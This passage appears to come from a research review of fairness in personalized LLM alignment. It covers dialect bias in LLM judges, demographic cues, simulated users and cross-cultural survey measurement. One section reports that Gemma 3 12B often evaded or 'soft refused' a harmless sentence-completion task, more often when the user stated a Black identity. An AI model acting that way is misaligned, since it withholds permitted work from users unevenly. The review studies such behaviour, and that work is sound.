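When the models rated tweets separately, they generally gave the standard versions higher ratings on positive traits and lower ratings on negative ones. The gaps were mostly larger when the models rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (Cohen's d) rose by about 52%. The counterfactual fairness gaps also grew, which shows that the ratings moved further apart. The rise in Cohen's d alone would not show this, because it can also rise when ratings made together vary less.

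The amplification was not universal, and the side-by-side effects were weaker in other versions of Llama than in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three main models. All three main models are now old, and they judged the traits of tweets rather than the quality of replies. The study is a reason to test an LLM judge in both formats, but we can't use its figures to estimate how large the effect would be for adherence.

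In pairwise judging, a judge sees two replies side by side and picks the better one. Suppose the judge's bias against AAE lowers a reply's score by 0.4 logits. An AAE reply will then beat an equally good reply in standard English 40% of the time. If seeing the two together doubles the bias to 0.8 logits, the AAE reply will win only 31% of the time. If both replies are in AAE, the penalty cancels, though the judge may still be worse at telling which is better.

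This matters for evaluations that compare a personalized reply with a default one, as the hay fever test does. The judge may mark the personalized reply down for using the user's dialect. If the evaluation isn't testing dialect, keeping both replies in the same dialect avoids the problem.

*Fairness or Fluency?*, a 2026 study of pairwise judging, cites evidence that LLM judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, regardless of its quality. This could put text in dialects that are rare in the training data at a disadvantage.

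Fixing the bias when a model rates tweets separately may not fix it when the model rates them side by side. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the standard version. After training, the bias shrank for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

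### When the model answers a dialect differently

A paired test of the scorer has to use existing replies. If the model writes a new reply to each version of a request, the replies may differ in quality, and a fair scorer should score them differently.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answered multiple-choice questions less accurately in non-standard dialects. Among MMLU questions that a model got right in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean English and African American English (AAE). This selection somewhat exaggerates the loss, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses that any rewording might change. In a better comparison by Yang, AAE reduced accuracy on reasoning problems by 3.09 points across nine small models, while random character errors and translation into other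 languages reduced it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. The gap between standard English and AAE also appeared in larger models, including GPT-5.5.

The better answer is harder to identify when users ask for recommendations. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, gave models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They worded each of 30 requests in Southern American English, in Indian English and in a mixture of Hindi and English. Compared with the Southern American English version, Llama 3.1 70B picked on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants for the mixed version and 3.8 more for the Indian English version. The larger of two open models from OpenAI showed no significant difference between dialects.

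The versions did not always match exactly. In one example, "I'm hungry" became "I'm dying of hunger". The model also used dialect as a hint about who was asking, much as it might use a stated identity. Even with perfect translations, we couldn't tell whether the extra Indian restaurants were good personalization or a stereotype, because the study had no real users who could say what they wanted to eat.

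### Which variety the reply should use

The same uncertainty applies to the wording of a reply. Suppose a user writes in AAE and the model could give the same content in AAE or standard English. Which reply is better depends on the user's preference, so the gap between a fair scorer's scores for the two replies should depend on it too.

| What the user wants | Better reply | Correct gap, standard minus AAE |
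|---|---|---|
| A reply in AAE | AAE | Negative |
| No preference | Neither | Zero |
| A reply in standard English | Standard | Positive |

The usual null hypothesis of zero difference between the replies is therefore right only if users have no preference or their preferences balance out. Suppose 60% of a group want standard English, 30% don't mind and 10% want AAE. A standard reply suits 90% of them and an AAE reply suits 40%, so a fair scorer should score the standard reply 50 points higher. If 60% wanted AAE and 10% wanted standard English, the AAE reply should score 50 points higher.

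The steering that Mire and colleagues found could be a bias, or it could accurately reflect what users want. Their accuracy result does not depend on which is true, because a request for someone else's PIN should be refused in either dialect.

Only evidence about users' preferences can settle which variety of English a model should use, and that evidence is limited so far. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety they wanted from a language model in seven situations. Respondents most often wanted either standard English throughout or an option to switch. They preferred standard English for completing emails and were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages.

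In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 students who regularly use AAE rated chatbot conversations. The standard English text chatbot received the best average rating on every characteristic, including trustworthiness. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, and an African American voice reading standard English did best. However, the students rated other people's conversations, and only the chatbot's turns had been translated into AAE, so the study doesn't show how people feel about a chatbot that replies in AAE when they use it themselves. Some of the AAE also relied on exaggerated phonetic spellings, which may have put the students off.

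Other evidence supports adapting replies to dialect. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) found that people who speak African American English or use the dialect features it tested were more likely to want replies to vary with dialect. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024) found that speakers of German dialects generally cared more about tools that understand dialect than about tools that produce it, but attitudes differed between communities.

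An assistant can also adopt only part of a dialect. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers of six national varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Scottish English, to compare two kinds of reply. The first used local vocabulary and spelling but only the grammar that linguists considered suitable for an assistant. The second copied all the features a user might produce. Speakers preferred the first in 80.65% of comparisons and the second in 4.23%. A scorer that rewards every dialect feature in a reply would therefore disagree with the speakers in most of these comparisons.

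None of this shows what a particular user wants in a given conversation. An evaluation of personalized alignment can treat the dialect of the reply as a preference like any other, asking participants which dialect they want for each kind of task and scoring the reply against their answer. If most of a group want standard English, the evaluation still needs separate tests for the members who want AAE, because scoring everyone by the majority's preference would count every standard English reply to them as a success.

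A model's default replies don't show whether it can meet such preferences. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-7B, used AAE features at under 1% of their normal rate by default, but at 57% when asked to reply in the user's variety. In all ten families of open models they examined, preference training favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singaporean English, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was. Near-identical standard replies can therefore hide differences in how training treated the dialects. But this compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the dialects' social status may not be the cause.

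Training a model to match dialects can make it use dialect when it shouldn't. When Kou and colleagues rewarded a small model for replying in AAE or Singaporean English, it began to insert dialect into replies to people who wrote standard English. A more careful training method nearly eliminated this, but the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English. An adherence test therefore needs probes from users who want their dialect matched, to catch models that always answer in standard English, and from users who don't, to catch models that copy everyone's dialect.

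## How the group is defined: stated identity, names, chat history and simulated users

Dialect is one of several signals a model can use to guess who is writing. Users can also state their identity, have a name that suggests it, or reveal it gradually through what they talk about. Premise four is that the group label identifies the people it names. A test that uses only one signal may measure how the model reacts to that signal, which can differ from how it treats the group.

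### How often users reveal who they are

Explicit statements of identity are the easiest signal to include in a test, but users rarely make them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had donated their complete histories. An LLM flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages revealed the user's age and 0.3% their gender, or about 0.5% and 0.1% of all messages. That still averages roughly one mention of gender per user, which a chatbot with memory could keep for every later conversation.

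Other signals are available more often. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that a chatbot can often see the name on the account, and that it has a conversation history once the user has sent a message. There seem to be no comparable counts of how often a name or a dialect reveals a user's group.

Zaman and Garimella also tested what a model can infer from chat history alone. They removed the messages in which users described themselves and had Llama 3.3 70B guess the age, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. It correctly identified 89% of the men but 50% of the women. It also identified 95% of Indian users and 53% of Pakistani ones, and often labeled the others American or British. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. The model's explanations relied on stereotypes, such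 as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man.

An auditor who labels users this way will compare groups that are partly mislabelled. Of the users the model labelled as women, 76% were women, and of those it labelled as men, 79% were men. If a chatbot met the preferences of 80% of men and 70% of women, the labelled groups would score about 78% and 72%, and the measured gap would shrink from 10 points to 5.5. This assumes mislabelled users get typical service for their gender. The gap would shrink further if the chatbot served women who ask technical questions worst, because the model would label many of them as men. Asking users which groups they belong to avoids this error.

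### Two comparisons of demographic signals

Two studies from January 2026 tested whether different signals of the same group lead to the same conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice on questions where the user's race and gender should make no difference. Each prompt used one of four signals to suggest the user's race (Black or white) or gender (male or female). One of the four, dialect, signalled only race.

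For every prompt, the researchers measured how far the signal shifted the model's answer from its answer without a signal. The correlation between these shifts averaged about 0.66 for the same racial group under different signals, and about 0.98 for Black and white users under the same signal. The choice of signal therefore affected the answers more than the choice of group did.

The figure of 0.98 doesn't rule out bias, because every signal also changes the text of the prompt. If adding any name makes a model more cautious about certain symptoms, the shifts for Black and white users will look alike even if the model treats one group slightly worse. To check for bias, Tonneau and colleagues compared the two groups' average outcomes in each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, one racial group clearly did better under one signal and the other clearly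 did better under another. The same was true of gender. An audit using a single signal would have differed from the majority of signals in 32% of the comparisons for race and 23% for gender.

The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the signal was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Signal | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
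|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "User is a Black male" | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | "User name is Tyrone" | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | An earlier question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Under 2% | Under 2% |

A signal can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's group from it. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English (AAE), yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. It was probably reacting to the wording itself. Users who write in AAE are affected whatever the cause, but the effect may not extend to Black users who write in standard English.

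Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of signaling a user's group to a model. Four used a name or a stated identity, placed in either the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the user's message. The other two used conversation histories, one set written by real people and the other by an LLM. Seven models answered 1,666 questions for ten personas, each defined by a single gender, racial group or age.

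Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different signals correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These high correlations don't necessarily contradict the results of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes in answers rather than the answers themselves. If a model recommends a salary of about $200,000 to every surgeon and $40,000 to every cashier, its answers will correlate almost perfectly across signals, even if one signal raises women's salaries by $2,000 and another lowers them by the same amount.

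The conclusions about groups depended on how the model learned the user's identity. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between personas in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when users stated their identity in their own message, in nine with human-written conversation histories, and in only one with names in the system prompt. Another signal led to exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. On two tasks, stated identities reversed the difference between Black and white personas that conversation histories had often shown.

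Some of the differences found with chat histories may be unrelated to the groups. The study used only five conversations per persona and did not control what they were about, so a few unusual topics could produce a significant result. It also tested old models, though Tonneau and colleagues found similar disagreement with the newer GPT-5.2.

Both studies recommend using several signals, and Tonneau and colleagues add that auditors should report results for each signal separately. Suppose group B scores 8 points lower with a stated identity, 1 point lower with a name and 2 points higher with a conversation history. The average, about 2 points lower, would describe none of these cases and would give the rarest signal the same weight as the most common one.

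### Stated profiles, and worse answers for some of them

Much of the concern about stated identities goes back to an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge and truthfulness. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. The models also declined to answer these users more often and were more often condescending. Newer models have replaced all three, and researchers have since asked whether the group or the biography causes the problem.

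In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) directly compared stated identity with dialect. They asked two open models to complete about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, users introduced themselves as a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, users gave no profile and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

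One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, often asked for the full prompt instead of completing the sentence, or evaded the task in some other way. Haq and Saldías call these responses soft refusals.

| How the user asked | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 |
| Stated white or Singaporean identity | 424 on average |
| AAE, no profile | 116 |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 |
| Singaporean English, no profile | 16 |

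Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. But much of the difference seems to come from having a profile at all. Without a profile, the model failed about as often with African American English as with standard English, and it failed far more often when a profile stated any identity. The choice of identity still mattered, since they estimate that a stated Black identity raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a stated white one.

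The result comes from one fairly small model, and the dialect was limited to a single instruction, which native speakers did not write. Still, it suggests that the early experiment is a poor guide to how models treat less educated or foreign users who never describe themselves. The experiment may better reflect how chatbots with memory treat users, because they can turn one remark into a permanent profile.

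### When a language model plays the user

Many personalization tests use simulated users, as the hay fever test does, because real ones are expensive to recruit. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice on 18 customer service tasks from an online shop. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. With real users in the United States, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English.

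The simulated customer, also GPT-4o, did not represent any group. The researchers had chosen tasks spread evenly from those it never completed to those it always completed, so its average success rate was 50%. Across the levels of difficulty, its success rate differed from that of real speakers by an average of 11.7 points for standard English and 20.3 points for AAE. A test with only this simulated customer would not have revealed the 11-point gap between the groups. Results also varied with the simulator. On the full set of 115 tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

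Simulated users may not answer as real people do, even when each is assigned to a group. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o mini fill in questionnaires as British people of a given age, gender and, in most cases, ethnicity. In the first of its four studies, 322 simulated people answered 15 questions about noticing the effects of climate change. The factor model that describes human answers fitted the simulated ones poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.827, below the usual minimum of 0.90.

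The researchers then tested invariance between the simulated men and women. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only about 0.01, which they count as partial metric invariance. Requiring equal intercepts as well reduced it to 0.640, so scalar invariance failed. Results were better in the later studies. With a questionnaire about computer skills, the factor model used for humans fitted well, although equal intercepts still lowered the CFI by about 0.02. With two new questionnaires about attitudes to AI, invariance between simulated men and women held at every level.

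These results are evidence about the model, not about real men and women. Every answer came from one model with fixed parameters, and the prompts for the two groups differed systematically only in the word for gender. If that word doesn't affect the model's answers, the simulated men and women are in effect the same respondents and will pass any invariance test. If it strongly affects the answers to a few questions, the test will fail, whether or not real men and women understand those questions differently. Simulating 10,000 more people would only measure the model's behavior more precisely.

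Changing a simulated user's gender can have very little effect on a model's answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work as those employees. Changing only the gender in a profile moved the answers by an average of 0.06 standard deviations. This small effect was reasonable here because the real men and women in the survey did not differ detectably either. But simulated groups that are nearly identical will look invariant in any survey, including one where real men and women use the scale differently.

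Some other details changed the models' answers more. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Simulated users can therefore reproduce some differences between group averages.

The models were much worse at reproducing the full pattern of human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several comparisons with the human data into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81, while a statistical method without a language model, fitted to data from 163 other employees, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly.

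A seemingly good match in factor structure can also be misleading. On the questions about engagement at work, the models' factor loadings had an average similarity of 0.859 to the human loadings, where 1 is a perfect match. But randomly shuffling the questions still gave a similarity of 0.764, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than random shuffling could.

### Richer and differently worded personas

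Adding detail to a persona only slightly improves a language model's predictions of a person's survey answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average human answer to each survey question from every person's answer and measured how well language models predicted the difference. On one set of 133 questions, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the remaining variation with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys.

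Random noise explains only part of the failure. In another dataset, people answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of the remaining variation was stable over time. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro more than most people do. The model recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning a model on human answers made its predictions more varied but less accurate about such individual differences.

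Personalized alignment is about these differences. An evaluation can specify which preferences matter for each probe, as the hay fever test does, so that the simulator doesn't have to predict them. But if the simulated user also has to react to details those preferences don't cover, such as the length or tone of an answer, its reaction will probably resemble the average person's.

The wording of a persona can also distort some groups more than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) prompted five open models in nine ways to take on personas from 15 combinations of race and gender. The models' self-descriptions were generally less varied for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than for other groups. One model wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when asked to think of a Hispanic person, but wrote all of them in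 English when the same identity came up in an interview. If a simulator makes members of group B too similar, B's adherence scores will also vary too little, and a test of strict invariance could fail for that reason alone.

### What simulated users are good for

Simulation is cheap enough to use before recruiting anyone. The main run by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, with 37 models and 100 profiles, cost roughly $90 to $160. Simulation can also produce results that are later confirmed with real people. Cipriani and colleagues had experts rate a pool of draft questions for each of their two questionnaires about AI, then used simulated answers to the best-rated questions to work out the factor structure. When about 300 real people answered the questions, the factor structures fit their answers acceptably, with CFIs of 0.963 and 0.943.

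An auditor could use simulated users in the same way to screen out probes that are ambiguous or that every response passes. This screening cannot show that the remaining probes are fair. In the depression questionnaire discussed earlier, simulated people showed a different pattern of differential item functioning (DIF) from real people.

Simulation also allows exact matching, which would be practically impossible with real people. Two simulated users can have the same preferences, history and requests and differ only in a name or a stated identity. If the auditor keeps their messages fixed, so that the simulator can't behave differently for the two, any difference in the responses must come from how the tested model reacts to the name or identity. Such a difference shows that the model can treat the two users differently, but the auditor needs real users to find out how often this happens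 and whether it makes the service worse.

### People who belong to several groups

Exact matching usually gives each simulated user one clear group, but real users often give conflicting signals. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of stereotypes in personalization, constructs conversations in which the user states one identity but mentions things that people associate with another, such as a woman whose favourite drink is beer. Other conversations contain only the statement or only the stereotype. Comparing the three kinds shows which signal a model follows. A test without such conflicts leaves out people like the women Llama misidentified as men.

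Groups also overlap. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups of American users grew with age.

| Age | Success, standard English | Success, AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

An audit with mostly young participants would therefore find a much smaller gap than one with mostly older participants. The last figure for AAE is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people. The study also recruited only white speakers of standard English and Black speakers of AAE, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Doing so would require Black speakers of standard English.

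An auditor who tests for DIF with logistic regression can give each group membership its own term instead of assigning each person to a single group. For example, the model could include one term for speaking AAE, one for being over 55, and one for the product of the two. The product term shows whether a probe is harder for older AAE speakers than the two separate effects would predict. People of mixed heritage can also be counted in more than one group. However, each added combination needs enough participants, and an auditor can only include memberships that someone recorded.

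Even a correctly defined group can have an average that describes none of its members. Suppose group B's members rate how long they want answers to be, from 1 (very short) to 5 (very long), and half choose 1 while the other half choose 5. A simulated member based on the group's average of 3 would want medium-length answers. A model that always wrote such answers would satisfy all the simulated members, even though none of the real members want answers of that length.

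## Cultures and value profiles: whether the target itself is comparable

The fifth premise is that the record of what users want is equally accurate in both groups and comparable between them. Developers often take this record from surveys. They turn the answers into a value profile, a description of what a person or group cares about, and score the model by how closely it follows the profile. If the survey misdescribes group B, a model can get a full score for following B's profile and still give B's members something they don't want.

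The errors can also enter training. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries to an international values survey. Language models turned these answers into about 500,000 requests to an assistant, each with one reply that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't. The researchers then trained separate models for five of the countries to prefer the fitting replies. The survey answers thus became the steering target, which is what training pushes a model towards.

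To check that real differences in values survived this process, Agarwal and colleagues used a classifier to predict which of the five countries each respondent came from. Its accuracy was 89.4% on the original answers and 78.0% on the generated replies, compared with 20% for random guessing. But people in one country may also answer alike because they read the same translation or use the scale in the same way, and either would help the classifier as much as shared values would.

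### How surveys distort a profile

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, separates two kinds of error in a survey answer:

observed answer = true view + country error + individual error

Averaging a survey's answers over many people mostly cancels out individual errors, such as misreading a question, but not country errors, which shift everyone in a country the same way.

Translation can make survey answers hard to compare across groups. If a translator renders "important" as "essential", fewer people will agree, whatever their values. People can also interpret a correctly translated question differently. The European Social Survey asks how much respondents resemble someone who wants the government to ensure safety against all threats. In 2023 and 2024, people in Ukraine may have thought of invasion and people in Portugal of burglary, so the same answer could reflect different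 wishes.

Response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way regardless of the question, such as agreeing with everything or choosing the extremes. Sokolov gives the example of two countries whose true average attitude is the same, 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. A preference for extreme answers in one country would move its average towards 4, while avoidance of them in the other would move its average towards 3. The measured averages could then differ by up to one point, a third of the scale's length, even though the countries' true averages are the same.

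To correct for a habit of agreeing, analysts can subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. This preserves how each person ranks the items, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall. It doesn't correct for a tendency to choose extreme ratings.

Anchoring vignettes are meant to correct differences in how people use a scale by having everyone rate the same invented people. Suppose a survey asks how blunt an assistant's criticism should be, from 1 to 5. It also describes Ana, who wants to hear only about serious problems, and Ben, who wants every mistake listed without any praise. Respondents rate how blunt Ana and Ben want the assistant to be, then rate how blunt they want it to be themselves.

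| Respondent | Rating of Ana | Rating of Ben | Own rating | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 2 | 5 | 4 | Between Ana and Ben |
| From group B | 2 | 4 | 4 | Level with Ben |

Both respondents gave themselves a 4, but the one from B wants blunter criticism. The analyst replaces each person's self-rating with their position relative to the vignettes.

This works only if people rate themselves on the scale the same way they rate Ana and Ben, and if both groups understand the descriptions the same way. The second condition again depends on translation. If "without any praise" sounds merely businesslike in one language and insulting in another, the two groups are in effect rating different descriptions of Ben.

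Another option is to make everyone use the scale in the same way. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 language models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with eight in each end column, so all participants used the extremes equally often. But a sort records only relative priorities, so someone who cares deeply about all 140 statements could produce the same sort as someone who cares about none.

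### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the largest comparison of current models with European survey answers. It uses the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The study selected 47 questions about values and opinions, on subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and tradition. Three of these had three alternative wordings each, for a total of 53 items. The study put every item to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral 20 times, in English, and took each model's most frequent answer. The main analysis excludes eight items that at least one model never answered.

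The agreement between a person p and a model m on question q is

A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

where a_p and a_m are their answers. The paper's appendix treats R as the length of the scale, which is 4 on a five-point item. If a respondent answers 2 and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The main text instead describes R as the number of possible answers. That would make the score 0.6, and no score on a five-point item could fall below 0.2.

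Each respondent has one score per model, averaged over the questions. To compare groups, Wightman and colleagues subtracted each model's overall average from the group's average for that model, then averaged the differences over the ten models.

| Comparison | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria (highest and lowest country) | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and the lowest-scoring religious groups (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians) | 0.051 |
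| Most and least comfortable on their household's income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

On a five-point item, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is between a third and a half of a step. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs also agreed more with the models. Some of these gaps probably come from real disagreement. The models that answered questions about gay rights and gender equality mostly supported equality, which lowers the scores of people with traditional views.

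Wightman and colleagues then tested how well they could predict a person's score. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance, depending on the model. That was roughly as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics explained together, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to resemble the whole sample, so differences in the make-up of national populations did not account for them.

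Every model therefore left more than half of the variance unexplained, even with 16 facts about each person. A steering target based on such facts would miss much of how users differ.

### Why the midpoint scores well

The agreement score rewards answers near the middle of the scale. With R = 4 and respondents spread evenly over the five answers, a model that always answers 3 averages 0.70, one that always answers 4 averages 0.65, and one that always answers 5 averages 0.50. For a respondent who answers 4, models that answer 3 or 5 both score 0.75, although only the 5 is on the respondent's side of the question.

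Response style can then create a gap between groups. Suppose groups A and B are each split evenly for and against something, but people in A answer 2 or 4 while people in B answer 1 or 5. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.75 with A and 0.50 with B. Its answer is neutral for both groups, and the groups may differ only in how they use the scale.

Wightman and colleagues checked for this by scoring an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. Its scores differed between social groups, but not in a pattern that could explain the main results. They also compared the models' scores for each respondent with how extreme that person's answers were. According to the appendix, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large scored clearly lower for people with extreme answers. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 instead of 4.6 as a model that tends towards the midpoint. These three models have the highest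 overall scores of the ten, from 0.70 to 0.75, so part of their lead may come from giving answers near the midpoint.

Given this check, extreme answering is unlikely to have produced the whole gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The check can't rule out that translation or differences in how respondents interpreted the questions contributed, since either can shift answers in one direction without making them more extreme.

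The study measures unprompted agreement, not personalization, because the models had no information about any respondent and gave everyone the same answers. Even with a perfect survey, the gap would therefore not show a difference in adherence. A model could disagree with most Bulgarians by default and still follow a Bulgarian user's stated preferences exactly. Low agreement does suggest that the model's default answers would have to change more for that user, and that mistakes in inferring the user's views will matter more. It provides little evidence about requests where opinions are irrelevant, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

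### The opinions that reward models favour

Reward models can lean towards some groups' opinions too. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle used the softmax formula to convert the scores into shares, then compared these with the share of each demographic group that chose each answer.

The overall level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for all respondents together. But the models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. If these models were used to score adherence to users' opinions, replacing one with another might therefore leave the same groups at a disadvantage. Elle also tried to shift the rewards towards a group's opinions by describing the group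 in the prompt, but this was not enough to remove the bias.

The reward models agreed best with people from the American South with less formal education, whereas the chatbots in the European study agreed more with educated people. The studies differ in models, countries and questions, but the softmax step could also contribute to the contrasting results. If two answers get rewards of 1.0 and 1.1, the formula gives them shares of 48% and 52%, so a reward model that barely distinguishes between answers will resemble a divided group more than a united one. That would fit the low agreement Elle found with people at the political extremes, and it is similar to the advantage of the midpoint.

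### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers have disputed for years whether surveys can be used to compare cultures at all, mainly in debates about the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to study how values change as countries develop. Their index of emancipative values averages 12 items on four themes: personal autonomy, choice (the acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality), gender equality and the people's voice in decisions.

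Alemán and Woods (2016) tested such indices with data from 1981 to 2014 and concluded that most were comparable only among a small number of Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov notes that their test of emancipative values used a modified index and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each. Sokolov's own test covered all ten zones, and the index failed even configural invariance, the weakest level of comparability. In every zone, at least one item had a weak, insignificant or negative link to the theme it was supposed to measure. Only the choice items passed, under a method that tolerates small differences between countries.

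These critics assume that a value is something in a person's mind that causes the person's answers. If the answers correlate with one another differently in two countries, the questions are probably not measuring the same value in both, and a difference in averages has no clear meaning.

Welzel and Inglehart rejected this premise in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). Their defence has three premises of its own:

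- The index describes societies and not individuals. Patterns can exist among national averages even if they are weak among the people of each country.
- The items define the index, much as exam results in several subjects define a grade average. They don't need a common cause, so they don't need to correlate.
- An index is valid if it predicts other things. Welzel and Inglehart report that their value measures explain 60–80% of the variation between about 100 countries in matters such as economic development and the performance of institutions.

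Sokolov replies that in Welzel and Inglehart's own theory, values change institutions by changing how individuals act, so individual values have to be measurable. The second premise also seems to conflict with how researchers use the index. If a future survey dropped the questions on one theme, researchers would probably estimate the index from the other three, which makes sense only if all four reflect something shared.

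Country-level measurement errors can inflate correlations between national averages. If a response style raises a country's answers to two questions, the averages will rise together even when the underlying views are unrelated. Sokolov estimated this effect for the correlation between the choice items and people's willingness to fight for their country. Correcting for measurement error in the choice items weakened the correlation only from −0.499 to −0.443.

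Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, first published online in 2021, argued that failed invariance tests often result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that factor models designed for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. They also said it was circular to defend an index by its predictive power, because correlating it with something else across countries already assumes that it is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agreed that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but argued that a biased measure can still produce the correlations a theory predicts. In *Against the mainstream*, Welzel and two colleagues maintained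 that the invariance failures they had examined did not reduce the index's power to explain and predict.

A user's score on the index is not a good steering target for personalized alignment, whether Welzel and Inglehart or their critics are right. Welzel and Inglehart hold that the index describes societies, so it may be good for studying why countries become democratic, but it was never meant to describe one person. If their critics are right, it isn't comparable between countries either.

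The Portrait Values Questionnaire has a better record. It builds on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, among them security, tradition and self-direction. The version in the European Social Survey briefly describes 21 people, such as one who wants to be rich, and respondents say how much each is like them. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies of earlier rounds of the survey that found metric invariance across countries. Metric invariance isn't enough to compare national averages, or agreement scores calculated from raw answers, because the intercepts can still differ. Also, only 21 of the 47 questions in the European comparison came from this questionnaire.

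On those 21 questions, country explained much less of the variance for most models than it did on the full set. A developer trying to reduce gaps between countries may therefore find large or small gaps depending on whether the target is abstract values or opinions on current issues. Wightman and colleagues point out that two people with the same abstract values can hold opposite views on practical matters.

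### Right percentages, wrong combinations

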